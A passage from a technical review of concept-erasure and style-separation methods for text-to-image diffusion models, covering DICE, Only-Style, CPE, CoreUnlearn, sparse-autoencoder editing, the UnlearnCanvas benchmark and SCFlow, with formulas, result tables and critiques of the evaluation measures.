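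DICE has a second mismatch, similar to the one in CASE's edit to the keys. It computes the style directions from the block's features but applies them to the keys and values, where the same directions may represent something else. Computing separate directions for the keys and the values would avoid this.

### Varying the strength from patch to patch

Van Gogh's manner may be stronger in a swirling sky than on a plain wall. DICE therefore gives each patch a style score. It measures the length of $xU_s$ for the patch's query, key and value, divides each length by the largest in the picture, and takes a weighted sum $S$ in which the value counts most and the query least. The strength of the edit is

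$$\gamma = \alpha_{\min} + \frac{\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(S - \tau)}}$$

With invented settings of $k = 10$, $\tau = 0.5$, $\alpha_{\min} = 0.2$ and $\alpha_{\max} = 1$, a patch of sky that scores 0.9 gets a strength of 0.99, and a patch of wall that scores 0.3 gets a strength of 0.30.

DICE divides each patch's score by the largest score in the same picture, so some patches score highly even when the picture has none of the target style. Prompts that request a protected artist must therefore be identified in advance. AdaVD's gate, by contrast, compares value vectors with the target directly.

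### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhang and colleagues tested DICE on the styles of Van Gogh, Adrian Ghenie and Chuck Close. They scored each edited image against five prompts that name only the style, such as "A work in the style of Van Gogh", and five that name only the content, such as "A picture of a road". Together, the scores show whether the edit removed the style or the content.

They also introduced a measure based on LPIPS, the perceptual distance between two images. For style, they take the distance between the edited image and a reference image in the target style, then subtract the distance between the unedited image and the same reference. A larger difference means that more of the style was removed. For content, the reference shows the same subject without the target style, and a smaller difference is better. The table averages their results over the prompts or reference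 images. ESD-x retrains the cross-attention layers, ESD-u retrains the rest of the network, and FMN (Forget-Me-Not) is another fine-tuning method.

| | CLIP score, style (lower is better) | CLIP score, content (higher is better) | LPIPS difference, style (higher is better) | LPIPS difference, content (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.89 | 25.81 | – | – |
| SPEED | 30.71 | 27.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
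| ESD-u | 27.95 | 27.25 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| ESD-x | 26.23 | 27.87 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| FMN | 27.59 | 24.90 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| MACE | 27.96 | 27.87 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SELECT | 29.39 | 26.65 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| DICE | 28.50 | 28.28 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

DICE has the best content score on both measures. By CLIP score, however, ESD-x removes considerably more style, and its content score is only 0.4 points lower than DICE's. That score is the second highest in the table and two points above the unedited model's. The CLIP scores therefore don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that ESD-x significantly damages content when it erases style, though their example images may show such damage.

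Content scores rise after most of the edits because a plain picture of a road matches "A photograph of a road" better than one in Van Gogh's style does. A high content score can therefore reflect removed style as well as preserved content. The LPIPS difference has the same problem, since removing the style brings a picture closer to a reference without that style. The LPIPS difference also doesn't compare the edited picture with the original, so an edit that produced an entirely different road could still score well.

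DICE's advantage on the LPIPS measure also varies, with a content difference of −0.133 in one of the two reported cases and −0.027 in the other. The evidence for better preservation is encouraging but thin, because the tests cover only three artists, use a measure that the researchers designed themselves and give uneven results.

The comparison also leaves out AdaVD, which the paper cites, and doesn't measure damage to other painters' styles. If DICE runs only when a prompt names a protected artist, it leaves ordinary Monet prompts unchanged, but a prompt that names both Monet and a protected artist would test whether it damages Monet's style. DICE finds the style directions in about 3 seconds, so adding a new artist is quick.

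### Which parts of DICE matter

Varying the strength from patch to patch seems to matter most. In a separate test, the average CLIP score for style was 31.64 before editing, 30.40 with a uniform strength and 28.78 with an adaptive strength. The content score also improved, from 26.69 to 27.24. But since content scores tend to rise as style disappears, the uniform strength may have been too weak. Trying several uniform strengths would have shown whether it was.

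Treating queries differently from keys and values made much less difference. Zhang and colleagues scored each version by subtracting its LPIPS content difference from its LPIPS style difference. The full method scored 0.057, and the three alternatives scored between 0.052 and 0.054. Suppressing style in the queries as well removed more of it, raising the average style difference from 0.08 to 0.13, but also raised the content difference from 0.03 to 0.08. The full method's style difference was 0.26 in the main comparison, so the test images affect this measure far more than the choice of edit does.

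DICE tested eight subspace sizes, from 8 to 32 directions. Traces of the artist's texture and palette remained with few directions, while new textures and artefacts appeared with many. Between 12 and 21 directions worked best, which is 4 to 7% of the 320 available and many more than the single direction AdaVD uses for a painter. This fits the idea that a style combines several properties, but the evidence consists of example images, and overlapping eigenvectors would also affect the best number of directions.

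DICE is unclear about when to record the features. The supplement recommends steps 100 to 400 out of 1,000, when the content is supposedly stable but the style has not fully formed, and describes steps 900 to 999 as the final phase of generation. The main text contrasts steps 0 to 400 with "early" ones, which suggests that the steps are numbered in the opposite direction. In the paper's test, the best values for content enhancement were between 0.3 and 0.9, although the main setting is 0.25.

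The paper's central claim is that the contrast improves on a subspace built from the two Van Gogh pictures alone. None of these tests checks this directly, as removing the Monet flower or setting $\lambda$ to zero would.

### When a style reference brings its subject along

The opposite failure occurs when a user wants to add a style and supplies a reference picture instead of naming the style. Objects from the reference then appear in the new picture, a problem researchers call content leakage. In an example from *Only-Style* (Aravanis, Filntisis et al., 2025), the reference is a car in vintage poster style, and parts of the car appear in pictures of a bear and a circus tent.

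DICE builds on StyleAligned, in which the new picture's self-attention layers use the reference's keys and values as well as their own. StyleAligned also adjusts the new picture's queries and keys to match the mean and spread of the reference's, which increases attention to the reference. This carries over colour and texture, but a patch of the new picture can just as easily copy part of the reference's subject, such as a headlight.

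Only-Style locates the reference's subject and limits its influence. Suppose the reference is a cat and the new picture should show a train:

1. Average the cross-attention weights for "cat" over the U-Net's innermost layers, and split the patches into two groups. The group with the higher weights marks the cat.
2. Generate the train halfway, with the reference's influence at some setting. Average the features of the patches most relevant to "cat" in the reference, and of those most relevant to "train" in the new picture, to get one vector for each subject.
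3. Compare every patch of the new picture with both vectors. A patch counts as leakage if its cosine similarity to the cat exceeds its similarity to the train by at least 0.1, and if at least one of the two similarities reaches 0.4.
4. Multiply the keys of the cat's patches by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and use a binary search to find the largest $\alpha$ that produces no leakage.

A patch with similarities of 0.62 to the cat and 0.45 to the train would count as leakage. One with 0.30 and 0.10 would not, because it probably belongs to the background.

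Scaling down the cat's keys spreads attention more evenly across its patches. If a query has a score of 4 with one of the cat's patches and 1 with a background patch, the softmax gives the cat's patch about 20 times as much weight. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the score of 4 falls to 2, and the ratio falls to about 2.7. At $\alpha = 0$, all the cat's patches have a score of 0 and receive equal weight, so they still contribute their average colour and texture but no longer a particular ear or paw. When Only-Style detects no leakage, it leaves the StyleAligned result unchanged.

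### How much leakage remains

Aravanis and colleagues tested the method on SDXL with 100 styles and four objects for each. They measured leakage by the CLIP cosine similarity between the new image and the name of the subject in the reference image. They also used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether that subject appeared in the new image. Two of the rival methods, InstantStyle and B-LoRA, are also designed to separate style from content.

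| | CLIP cosine with the reference's subject | No reference subject seen by LLaVA | Requested subject seen by LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAligned | 0.231 | 58.3% | 85.0% |
| InstantStyle | 0.220 | 79.3% | 94.0% |
| B-LoRA | 0.223 | 78.6% | 94.7% |
| Only-Style | 0.215 | 83.0% | 95.7% |
| No style reference | 0.210 | 83.3% | 96.3% |

Only-Style comes close on every measure to a model that uses no reference. Nothing can leak into that model's pictures, but it scores only 83.3% in the middle column because LLaVA sometimes detects objects that are not there and some pairs, such as a cup and a plate, naturally appear together. CSGO, another method in the comparison, reached 90.8% in the same column, but its low leakage means little because it drew the requested subject in only 73.2% of pictures.

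Measuring how much style survives is harder. Aravanis and colleagues used features from DINO, an image-recognition network, to measure how similar the new picture is to its reference. Similarity was 0.372 with StyleAligned, 0.345 with Only-Style and 0.225 without any sharing. To test the measure, they generated the same object in different styles, and similarity was still 0.326. Leaked content raises the score almost as much as shared style does, so the score can't show how much of StyleAligned's small lead comes from style.

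In a study with 100 participants and 800 comparisons against each rival method, people preferred Only-Style to StyleAligned 357 times and preferred StyleAligned 137 times. They could not decide in the other 306 comparisons, partly because the two methods produce identical pictures when there is no leakage. In the comparisons with InstantStyle, people preferred Only-Style 319 times and InstantStyle 210 times, and could not decide 271 times.

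The search adapts $\alpha$ to each picture. A fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 reduced leakage just as well (0.214) but weakened the style even where nothing had leaked. The search also increases the time for a pair of pictures from 29 seconds to 1 minute 46 seconds. The vector for the subject can contain some of its style, which the method then removes as leakage. And because Only-Style depends on locating the subject, it helps little when the style lies in how the artist draws that subject, as with the line of Kirchner's figures.

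Leakage persists in newer models. In *Salvation Lies Within* (2026), one method for FLUX.2 added a cyberpunk woman when given cyberpunk reference pictures and a prompt for mountains and a lake at sunrise.

Several recent methods identify leaked content by its direction in an embedding space rather than by its location. *CleanStyle* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to the embedding of a style reference and finds that the weakest components often contain unwanted content, so it suppresses them gradually. *TRACE* (2026) estimates separate content and style subspaces in CLIP's embedding space from 3,150 generated pictures that combine 350 subjects with 100 styles, a much broader contrast than DICE's three pictures. Each subject appears in ten styles, which makes the method less likely to mistake a subject for part of a style. *SafeStyle* (2026) treats some features as belonging to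 both content and style, and protects this overlap instead of removing it.

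## Learned and nonlinear separation

UCE, double projections and CASE choose their matrices differently, but each applies the same matrix to every prompt. If such a linear edit leaves several retained concepts unchanged, it also leaves unchanged any target that is a linear combination of them. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) made a statistical version of this argument in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*. Their method, CPE, adds a learned gate that turns the edit on only when it detects the target.

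### The limit on linear edits

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the retained embeddings, and let the target be $t = \sum_i a_i r_i$. If the edited matrix $W$ gives every $r_i$ the same output as the original matrix, then

$$W t = \sum_i a_i W r_i = \sum_i a_i W_{\text{old}}\, r_i = W_{\text{old}}\, t$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose an editor wants to keep both Monet, at $(5, 0)$, and another painter, at $(0, 5)$. Van Gogh's vector is $(3, 4) = 0.6\,(5, 0) + 0.8\,(0, 5)$, so any linear edit that leaves the other two vectors unchanged also leaves Van Gogh's unchanged.

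Allowing the retained vectors to change slightly doesn't help much. If neither moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the Van Gogh vector moves by at most $1.4\varepsilon$. It has length 5, so reducing it to zero must move at least one retained vector by about 3.6. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 768 linearly independent retained embeddings would span the whole space, so no linear edit could leave them all unchanged.

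Lee and colleagues consider retained concepts that vary at random. They first prove that the change in a cross-attention layer's output is at most a weighted sum of $\|\Delta W_K E\|$ and $\|\Delta W_V E\|$ over the heads, where $E$ holds the prompt's token embeddings. This assumes that the embeddings and image features have limited size. They then assume that retained tokens come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters with weights $\pi_r$, means $\mu_r$ and the same variance $\sigma_r^2$ in every direction. For one token $e$, the average squared change is

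$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W e\|^2 = \|\Delta W\|_F^2 \sum_r \pi_r \sigma_r^2 + \sum_r \pi_r \|\Delta W \mu_r\|^2$$

A careful editor may be able to make the second term zero, but the first depends only on the size of $\Delta W$, which must be large enough to move the target.

The size of this effect depends on the number of targets. Moving a target of length $L$ by a distance $\Delta$ requires $\|\Delta W\|_F \ge \Delta/L$. Suppose the retained tokens' scatter around their means is about as large as the target, so $\sigma^2 = L^2/768$. With one target, the first term then allows a typical retained token to move as little as 4% as far as the target. With 100 orthogonal targets, it must move at least 36% as far. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against erasing many painters than against erasing one.

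Its assumption of equal variance in every direction is also pessimistic, because real embeddings vary less in some directions than in others, and an editor can use those directions. The first theorem gives only an upper bound on the change in the layer's output, so a large bound doesn't prove that images change.

### CPE: learning when to edit

A gate avoids the limit by making the edit depend on the input:

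$$e \;\mapsto\; W_{\text{old}}\, e + g(e)\,\Delta W e$$

If $g$ is 1 at $(3, 4)$ and 0 at $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$, the edit can erase Van Gogh and leave the other two painters unchanged. The output for a combination of embeddings is then no longer the same combination of their outputs. AdaVD's gate works this way too, but its formula is fixed, whereas CPE learns its gate from examples. Lee and colleagues prove that a perfect detector of the target would leave retained concepts unchanged. This is true almost by definition, and it replaces the geometric problem with the problem of recognizing the target.

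CPE trains a separate gate for each target. A small attention step first mixes the prompt's token embeddings, so that the gate can respond to "Bill" before "Clinton" but not before "Murray". A learned vector then scores each mixed token, and a sigmoid converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of a low-rank edit CPE adds to the keys and values. With several targets, only the gate with the highest value acts on each token. A gate adds less than 0.01% to the model's parameters. Because it is nonlinear, it cannot be merged into the weight matrices, so anyone with a copy of the model can delete it.

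The training has three parts:

1. An erasing loss moves the target's keys and values to those of a substitute and somewhat beyond. If the target's value is $(3, 4)$ and the substitute's is $(5, 0)$, the setting for styles aims for $(6, -2)$.
2. An anchoring loss pushes the gated edit towards zero for concepts similar to the target, which a language model suggests. CPE adds noise to these anchors and blends pairs of them, so that the gate does not merely memorise a short list.
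3. An adversarial stage learns changes to the target's embedding that bring back its original keys and values, then retrains the gate to block them.

Lee and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first four columns below are CLIP scores, and the last is the share of celebrity portraits that a face detector recognised.

| | Erased styles | Other styles | Characters | Everyday captions | Celebrities |
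|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.63 | 28.96 | 29.14 | 31.34 | 90.9% |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 25.20 | 29.52 | 81.4% |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 19.71 | 19.17 | 3.7% |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 24.56 | 29.51 | 10.8% |
| CPE | 20.67 | 28.95 | 29.14 | 31.26 | 89.8% |

CPE erases about as much as ESD-x, with almost no measurable loss on other concepts. MACE preserves the other styles well but severely degrades images of celebrities, so a test that covers only one kind of retained concept can be misleading.

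The best evidence for the gate comes from a test that erased 50 celebrities. When Lee and colleagues trained the same low-rank edits without gates, the detector recognised 9.8% of the erased celebrities, compared with 0.4% with gates, and the CLIP score for artists' styles fell from 29.01 to 25.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear methods because a rank-one edit is a weak example of them. The anchors also matter, since recognition of other celebrities fell from 88.3% to 72.5% without the anchoring loss.

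The gate decides when to edit, but it doesn't divide a painter's style from his subjects.

### CoreUnlearn: learning which part to edit

Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026), in *CoreUnlearn*, try to find the part of a concept that an edit most needs to change. They describe their method, from June 2026, as splitting a concept's embedding, but it actually splits a difference between noise predictions:

$$\Delta f = \epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)$$

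This is the difference that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. An encoder network compresses $\Delta f$ into four codes, and a decoder turns them into four components that add up to approximately $\Delta f$. The components should behave as follows:

| | Unaffected by the text | Changes with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the starting noise | Fixed component | Concept component |
| Changes with the starting noise | Image component | Mixed component |

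The names in the table are labels used only in this explanation. Zhao and colleagues reason that a concept such as Van Gogh's style should appear with any starting noise but disappear when the prompt changes.

To train the split, they compute $\Delta f$ for the same prompt with two different noises, swap the fixed-component and concept-component codes between the two, and decode the results. Neither code should depend on the noise, so the loss penalises any change the swap causes. They also add random noise to the prompt's embedding and swap the fixed-component and image-component codes, which should not depend on the text.

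CoreUnlearn then fine-tunes the cross-attention weights to push the concept component away from its original value while holding the other three in place and preserving the predictions for an empty prompt. It stops when the concept component has moved by 3% of the length of $\Delta f$, so it alters the component rather than deleting it. The editor doesn't have to choose a substitute or list concepts to retain.

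They tested nine artists' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a classifier to recognise them.

| | Target style recognised | Other styles recognised | FID, other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.9% | 98.9% | 0 |
| UCE | 9.1% | 89.5% | 51.9 |
| ESD | 7.0% | 94.3% | 38.2 |
| CoreUnlearn | 7.9% | 95.6% | 35.8 |

The improvement over ESD is small. UCE was at a disadvantage because every method in the test could use only the empty prompt for preservation, whereas UCE normally uses a list of concepts to preserve. CoreUnlearn did better on objects, where a classifier recognised 9.4% of targets and 87.8% of other objects, compared with 15.2% and 83.8% for ESD. On Stable Diffusion 2, however, the classifier still recognised 31.4% of the erased styles.

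### What makes a component critical

The training objective restricts what the stable components may contain but doesn't require them to contain anything, so it does not guarantee that the concept component contains the concept. The encoder could put all the information into the mixed component and keep the other three codes constant. If the reconstruction were also perfect, every loss would be zero, because exchanging constant codes changes nothing. Only the limited size of the codes, or the way the networks happen to learn, can prevent this. This is another case of the ambiguity that identifiability theorems describe.

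Zhao and colleagues therefore compared edits aimed at each of the four components. All four edits largely removed the target. Editing the concept or image component damaged other concepts least, but editing the image component left more of the target behind. By this test, the concept component is "critical" in the sense that editing it offers the best compromise between removing the target and preserving other concepts, though other components also matter for drawing the target.

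A second experiment varied the noise added to the text when erasing Picasso. With no added noise, the text exchange swaps identical codes, so training provides no information about which components depend on the text. At every noise setting, including zero, the classifier recognised Picasso in only about 1 to 2% of images. Adding noise raised recognition of other styles from 86.1% to as much as 91.0%. The text split therefore seems to help preserve other styles, but it has little effect on erasure.

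Even a perfect split of this kind would put Kirchner's women in the concept component, because they appear with any starting noise and disappear when his name is removed from the prompt. One could check this by adding Kirchner's concept component to the prediction for a landscape and looking for figures.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a much finer split. It represents an activation $x$ using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

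$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b'), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, like those in a subspace. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each direction contributes to $\hat{x}$ only when its own entry of $f(x)$ is positive.

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, a paper from October 2026, use existing autoencoders for four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo. They run the model on 50 prompts that contain the target and on others that do not, and give each feature a score:

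$$s_f = \frac{\mu_f^{\text{with}}}{\sum_k \mu_k^{\text{with}}} - \frac{\mu_f^{\text{without}}}{\sum_k \mu_k^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\mu_f$ is the feature's average activation. A feature that accounts for 8% of a block's activity with Van Gogh's name in the prompt and 1% without it scores 0.07. The method picks the block containing the highest-scoring feature, then keeps every feature in that block with at least a fifth of the top score.

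The method multiplies the top feature by a negative number, −7 for Van Gogh, and scales the other selected features by smaller amounts in proportion to their scores. The decoder converts the result into a corrected output for the block. Xiahou and colleagues then fine-tune only this block to produce the corrected outputs for the target and its original outputs for other prompts. They record the block's inputs in advance so that training doesn't run the rest of the model, and 100 passes through the data take about 11 minutes. The edit is part of the weights, so it doesn't slow generation and there is no separate module to delete.

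The table shows the results for images generated in four steps. FID compares images of other concepts before and after the edit.

| Target | Main role of the chosen block | Features | Target absent, unedited | Target absent, edited | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Colour and style | 2 | 7.7% | 62.5% | 38.40 |
| Nudity | Composition | 2 | 11.6% | 97.6% | 39.09 |
| Church | Composition | 8 | 0.8% | 70.4% | 21.79 |
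| Parachute | Composition | 9 | 2.0% | 46.0% | 22.79 |

The search chose different blocks for Van Gogh and for the two objects, which suggests the network partly separates style from content by depth. Xiahou and colleagues think objects need more features because they have several distinct parts, such as a church's spires and walls. But Van Gogh is the only style they tested, and in SDXL the same search found five features for his style.

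Using few features did not make the style edit precise. UCE removed Van Gogh's style from 52.6% of images with an FID of 11.25. Concept Acupuncturist's erasure rate was ten percentage points higher, but its FID was more than three times as high. In one-step generation, erasing Van Gogh's style could also change the image's main subject. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this partly to the style's influence on the whole image and recommend a milder multiplier of −5 or −6.

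### UnlearnCanvas: does erasing style spare the object?

Tu and colleagues tested CE-SDWV on UnlearnCanvas, which addresses this question directly because it crosses 50 styles with 20 objects. *SPARE* (2026) uses the term cross-domain retention for accuracy on objects after erasing a style, or on styles after erasing an object. *I-CARE* (2026) points out that recognition is nearly perfect before the edit, so any large drop is probably due to the erasure.

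*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods on the benchmark. SAeUron, SAEmnesia and the paper's own method, SAEParate, use sparse autoencoders during generation.

| | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
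| EDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% | 86.7% | 94.0% | 48.5% |
| SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAEmnesia | 96.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEParate | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

EDiff, a fine-tuning method, keeps nearly all objects when it erases a style but loses half the styles when it erases an object. Good results on style erasure therefore don't imply good results on object erasure. SAEParate averages 97.1% over the six columns, while CE-SDWV's results, reported earlier, average 97.0%. CE-SDWV edits text embeddings with an operation very close to a linear projection, so SAEParate's learned nonlinear split offers no clear advantage on this test.

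A harder test is to erase one combination, such as dogs in Cartoon style, while keeping cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles.

| | Combination removed | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Unrelated combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
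| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

The limit on linear edits helps explain why this is so hard. If style and object each contributed a separate vector and the two simply added, then

$$v_{\text{cartoon dog}} = v_{\text{cartoon flower}} + v_{\text{ink dog}} - v_{\text{ink flower}}$$

A linear edit that preserved the three combinations on the right would also preserve the cartoon dog. So if style and content had perfectly separate directions, no linear edit could do this task. The task requires a component that responds to the specific combination of style and content.

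SAEParate adds a hidden layer to the autoencoder's encoder and a loss that groups activations with the same label and pushes the others apart. For this test, each combination has its own label. The two additions worked best together in a smaller test on objects, where the ordinary autoencoder removed 58.1% of targets, the extra layer alone 47.6%, the extra loss alone 83.8%, and both together 95.6%. However, the method is trained on labelled prompts that include the benchmark's own styles and objects, so it has more guidance than most of the methods it is compared with.

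### Images that pass the classifier but look broken

The benchmark's accuracy scores don't measure image quality. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to look for artefacts, such as grey patches, after erasing objects. It found them in 57.0% of SAeUron's images and 49.8% of SAEmnesia's, but in only 2% of images from the unedited model. In a check on 150 images, people found more artefacts in SAEmnesia's output than the vision-language model did.

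They trace the problem to the negative multipliers. A feature's activation is never negative in training, so reversing it can produce activations that the diffusion model has never encountered. Their alternative uses the autoencoder only to locate the object, then replaces those patches with randomly chosen patches from elsewhere in the same feature map. Artefacts fell to 16.3% with SAeUron and 15.5% with SAEmnesia. Recognition of styles after erasing an object also improved, from 74.1% to 86.6% and from 88.5% to 98.0%. (The first figure is well below the 95.6% in Kim and colleagues' table, so SAeUron's results depend heavily on its settings.)

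This repair is unlikely to work for a painter's style, which can occupy every patch and leave no clean ones to copy. In that case, the method inserts random noise. Concept Acupuncturist may also have the original problem, because it trains its block to reproduce outputs made with negative multipliers.

### SCFlow: learning to merge, then running backwards

Ma, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *SCFlow*, released in August 2025, train a network to combine style and content and then run it in reverse to separate them. They work with CLIP's image embeddings instead of pixels. Each training example starts with two pictures, such as a Cubist dog and a watercolour forest, and ends with two copies of a watercolour dog:

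$$x_0 = [\,z_{\text{dog, Cubist}},\; z_{\text{forest, watercolour}}\,], \qquad x_1 = [\,z_{\text{dog, watercolour}},\; z_{\text{dog, watercolour}}\,]$$

The method, flow matching, draws a straight line between the two points, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, and trains a network $v$ to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from $x_t$ and $t$. Following the predicted direction from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ merges the content of the first picture with the style of the second. Moving back to $t = 0$ from two copies of a finished picture gives separate embeddings for its content and style.

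The reverse process cannot recover the Cubism or the forest, because the watercolour dog contains neither. Ma and colleagues found that it fills these gaps with something close to the average style and the average content of the data set. A short calculation explains why. They use a single step by default, and a network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of $x_1 - x_0$. One full step backwards from $x_1$ therefore ideally gives

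$$x_1 - v(x_1, 1) = x_1 - \mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_0 \mid x_1] = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_1]$$

The first half is the average embedding of dogs over all styles, and the second is the average embedding of watercolours over all contents. Ma and colleagues attribute the separation to the reversibility of merging. In a single step, however, the separation comes from averaging over suitable pairs, and a network trained directly to predict those averages should produce the same result.

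The separation therefore depends on the training data. Ma and colleagues collected 10,000 photographs and used ControlNet, which generates images that follow the structure of a given picture, to render each one in 51 styles. This produced 510,000 images in which every style appears with every content. If Kirchner were one of the styles, his name would appear with dogs and forests as often as with women, and the women would largely average out. The data also determines what SCFlow learns as style. Because ControlNet keeps much of the original structure, SCFlow probably learns colour and texture better than changes of shape, such as Roerich's mountain-like trees.

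SCFlow separates this kind of data well. When Ma and colleagues automatically grouped its embeddings, the groups matched the 51 style labels with a score of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary CLIP embeddings scored 0.40, and those from CSD, a model trained to represent style, scored 0.72. For the 200 content labels, SCFlow scored 0.84 and CLIP scored 0.54.

The advantage is much smaller on real pictures. In a search for paintings by the same artist on WikiArt, the first result was correct 65.3% of the time with SCFlow, 64.6% with CSD and 59.4% with CLIP. On ImageNet photographs, SCFlow recognised content slightly less well than CLIP (66.3% against 67.1%). The WikiArt test also does not measure style alone, because recognising an artist's favourite subjects would help to find their other paintings.
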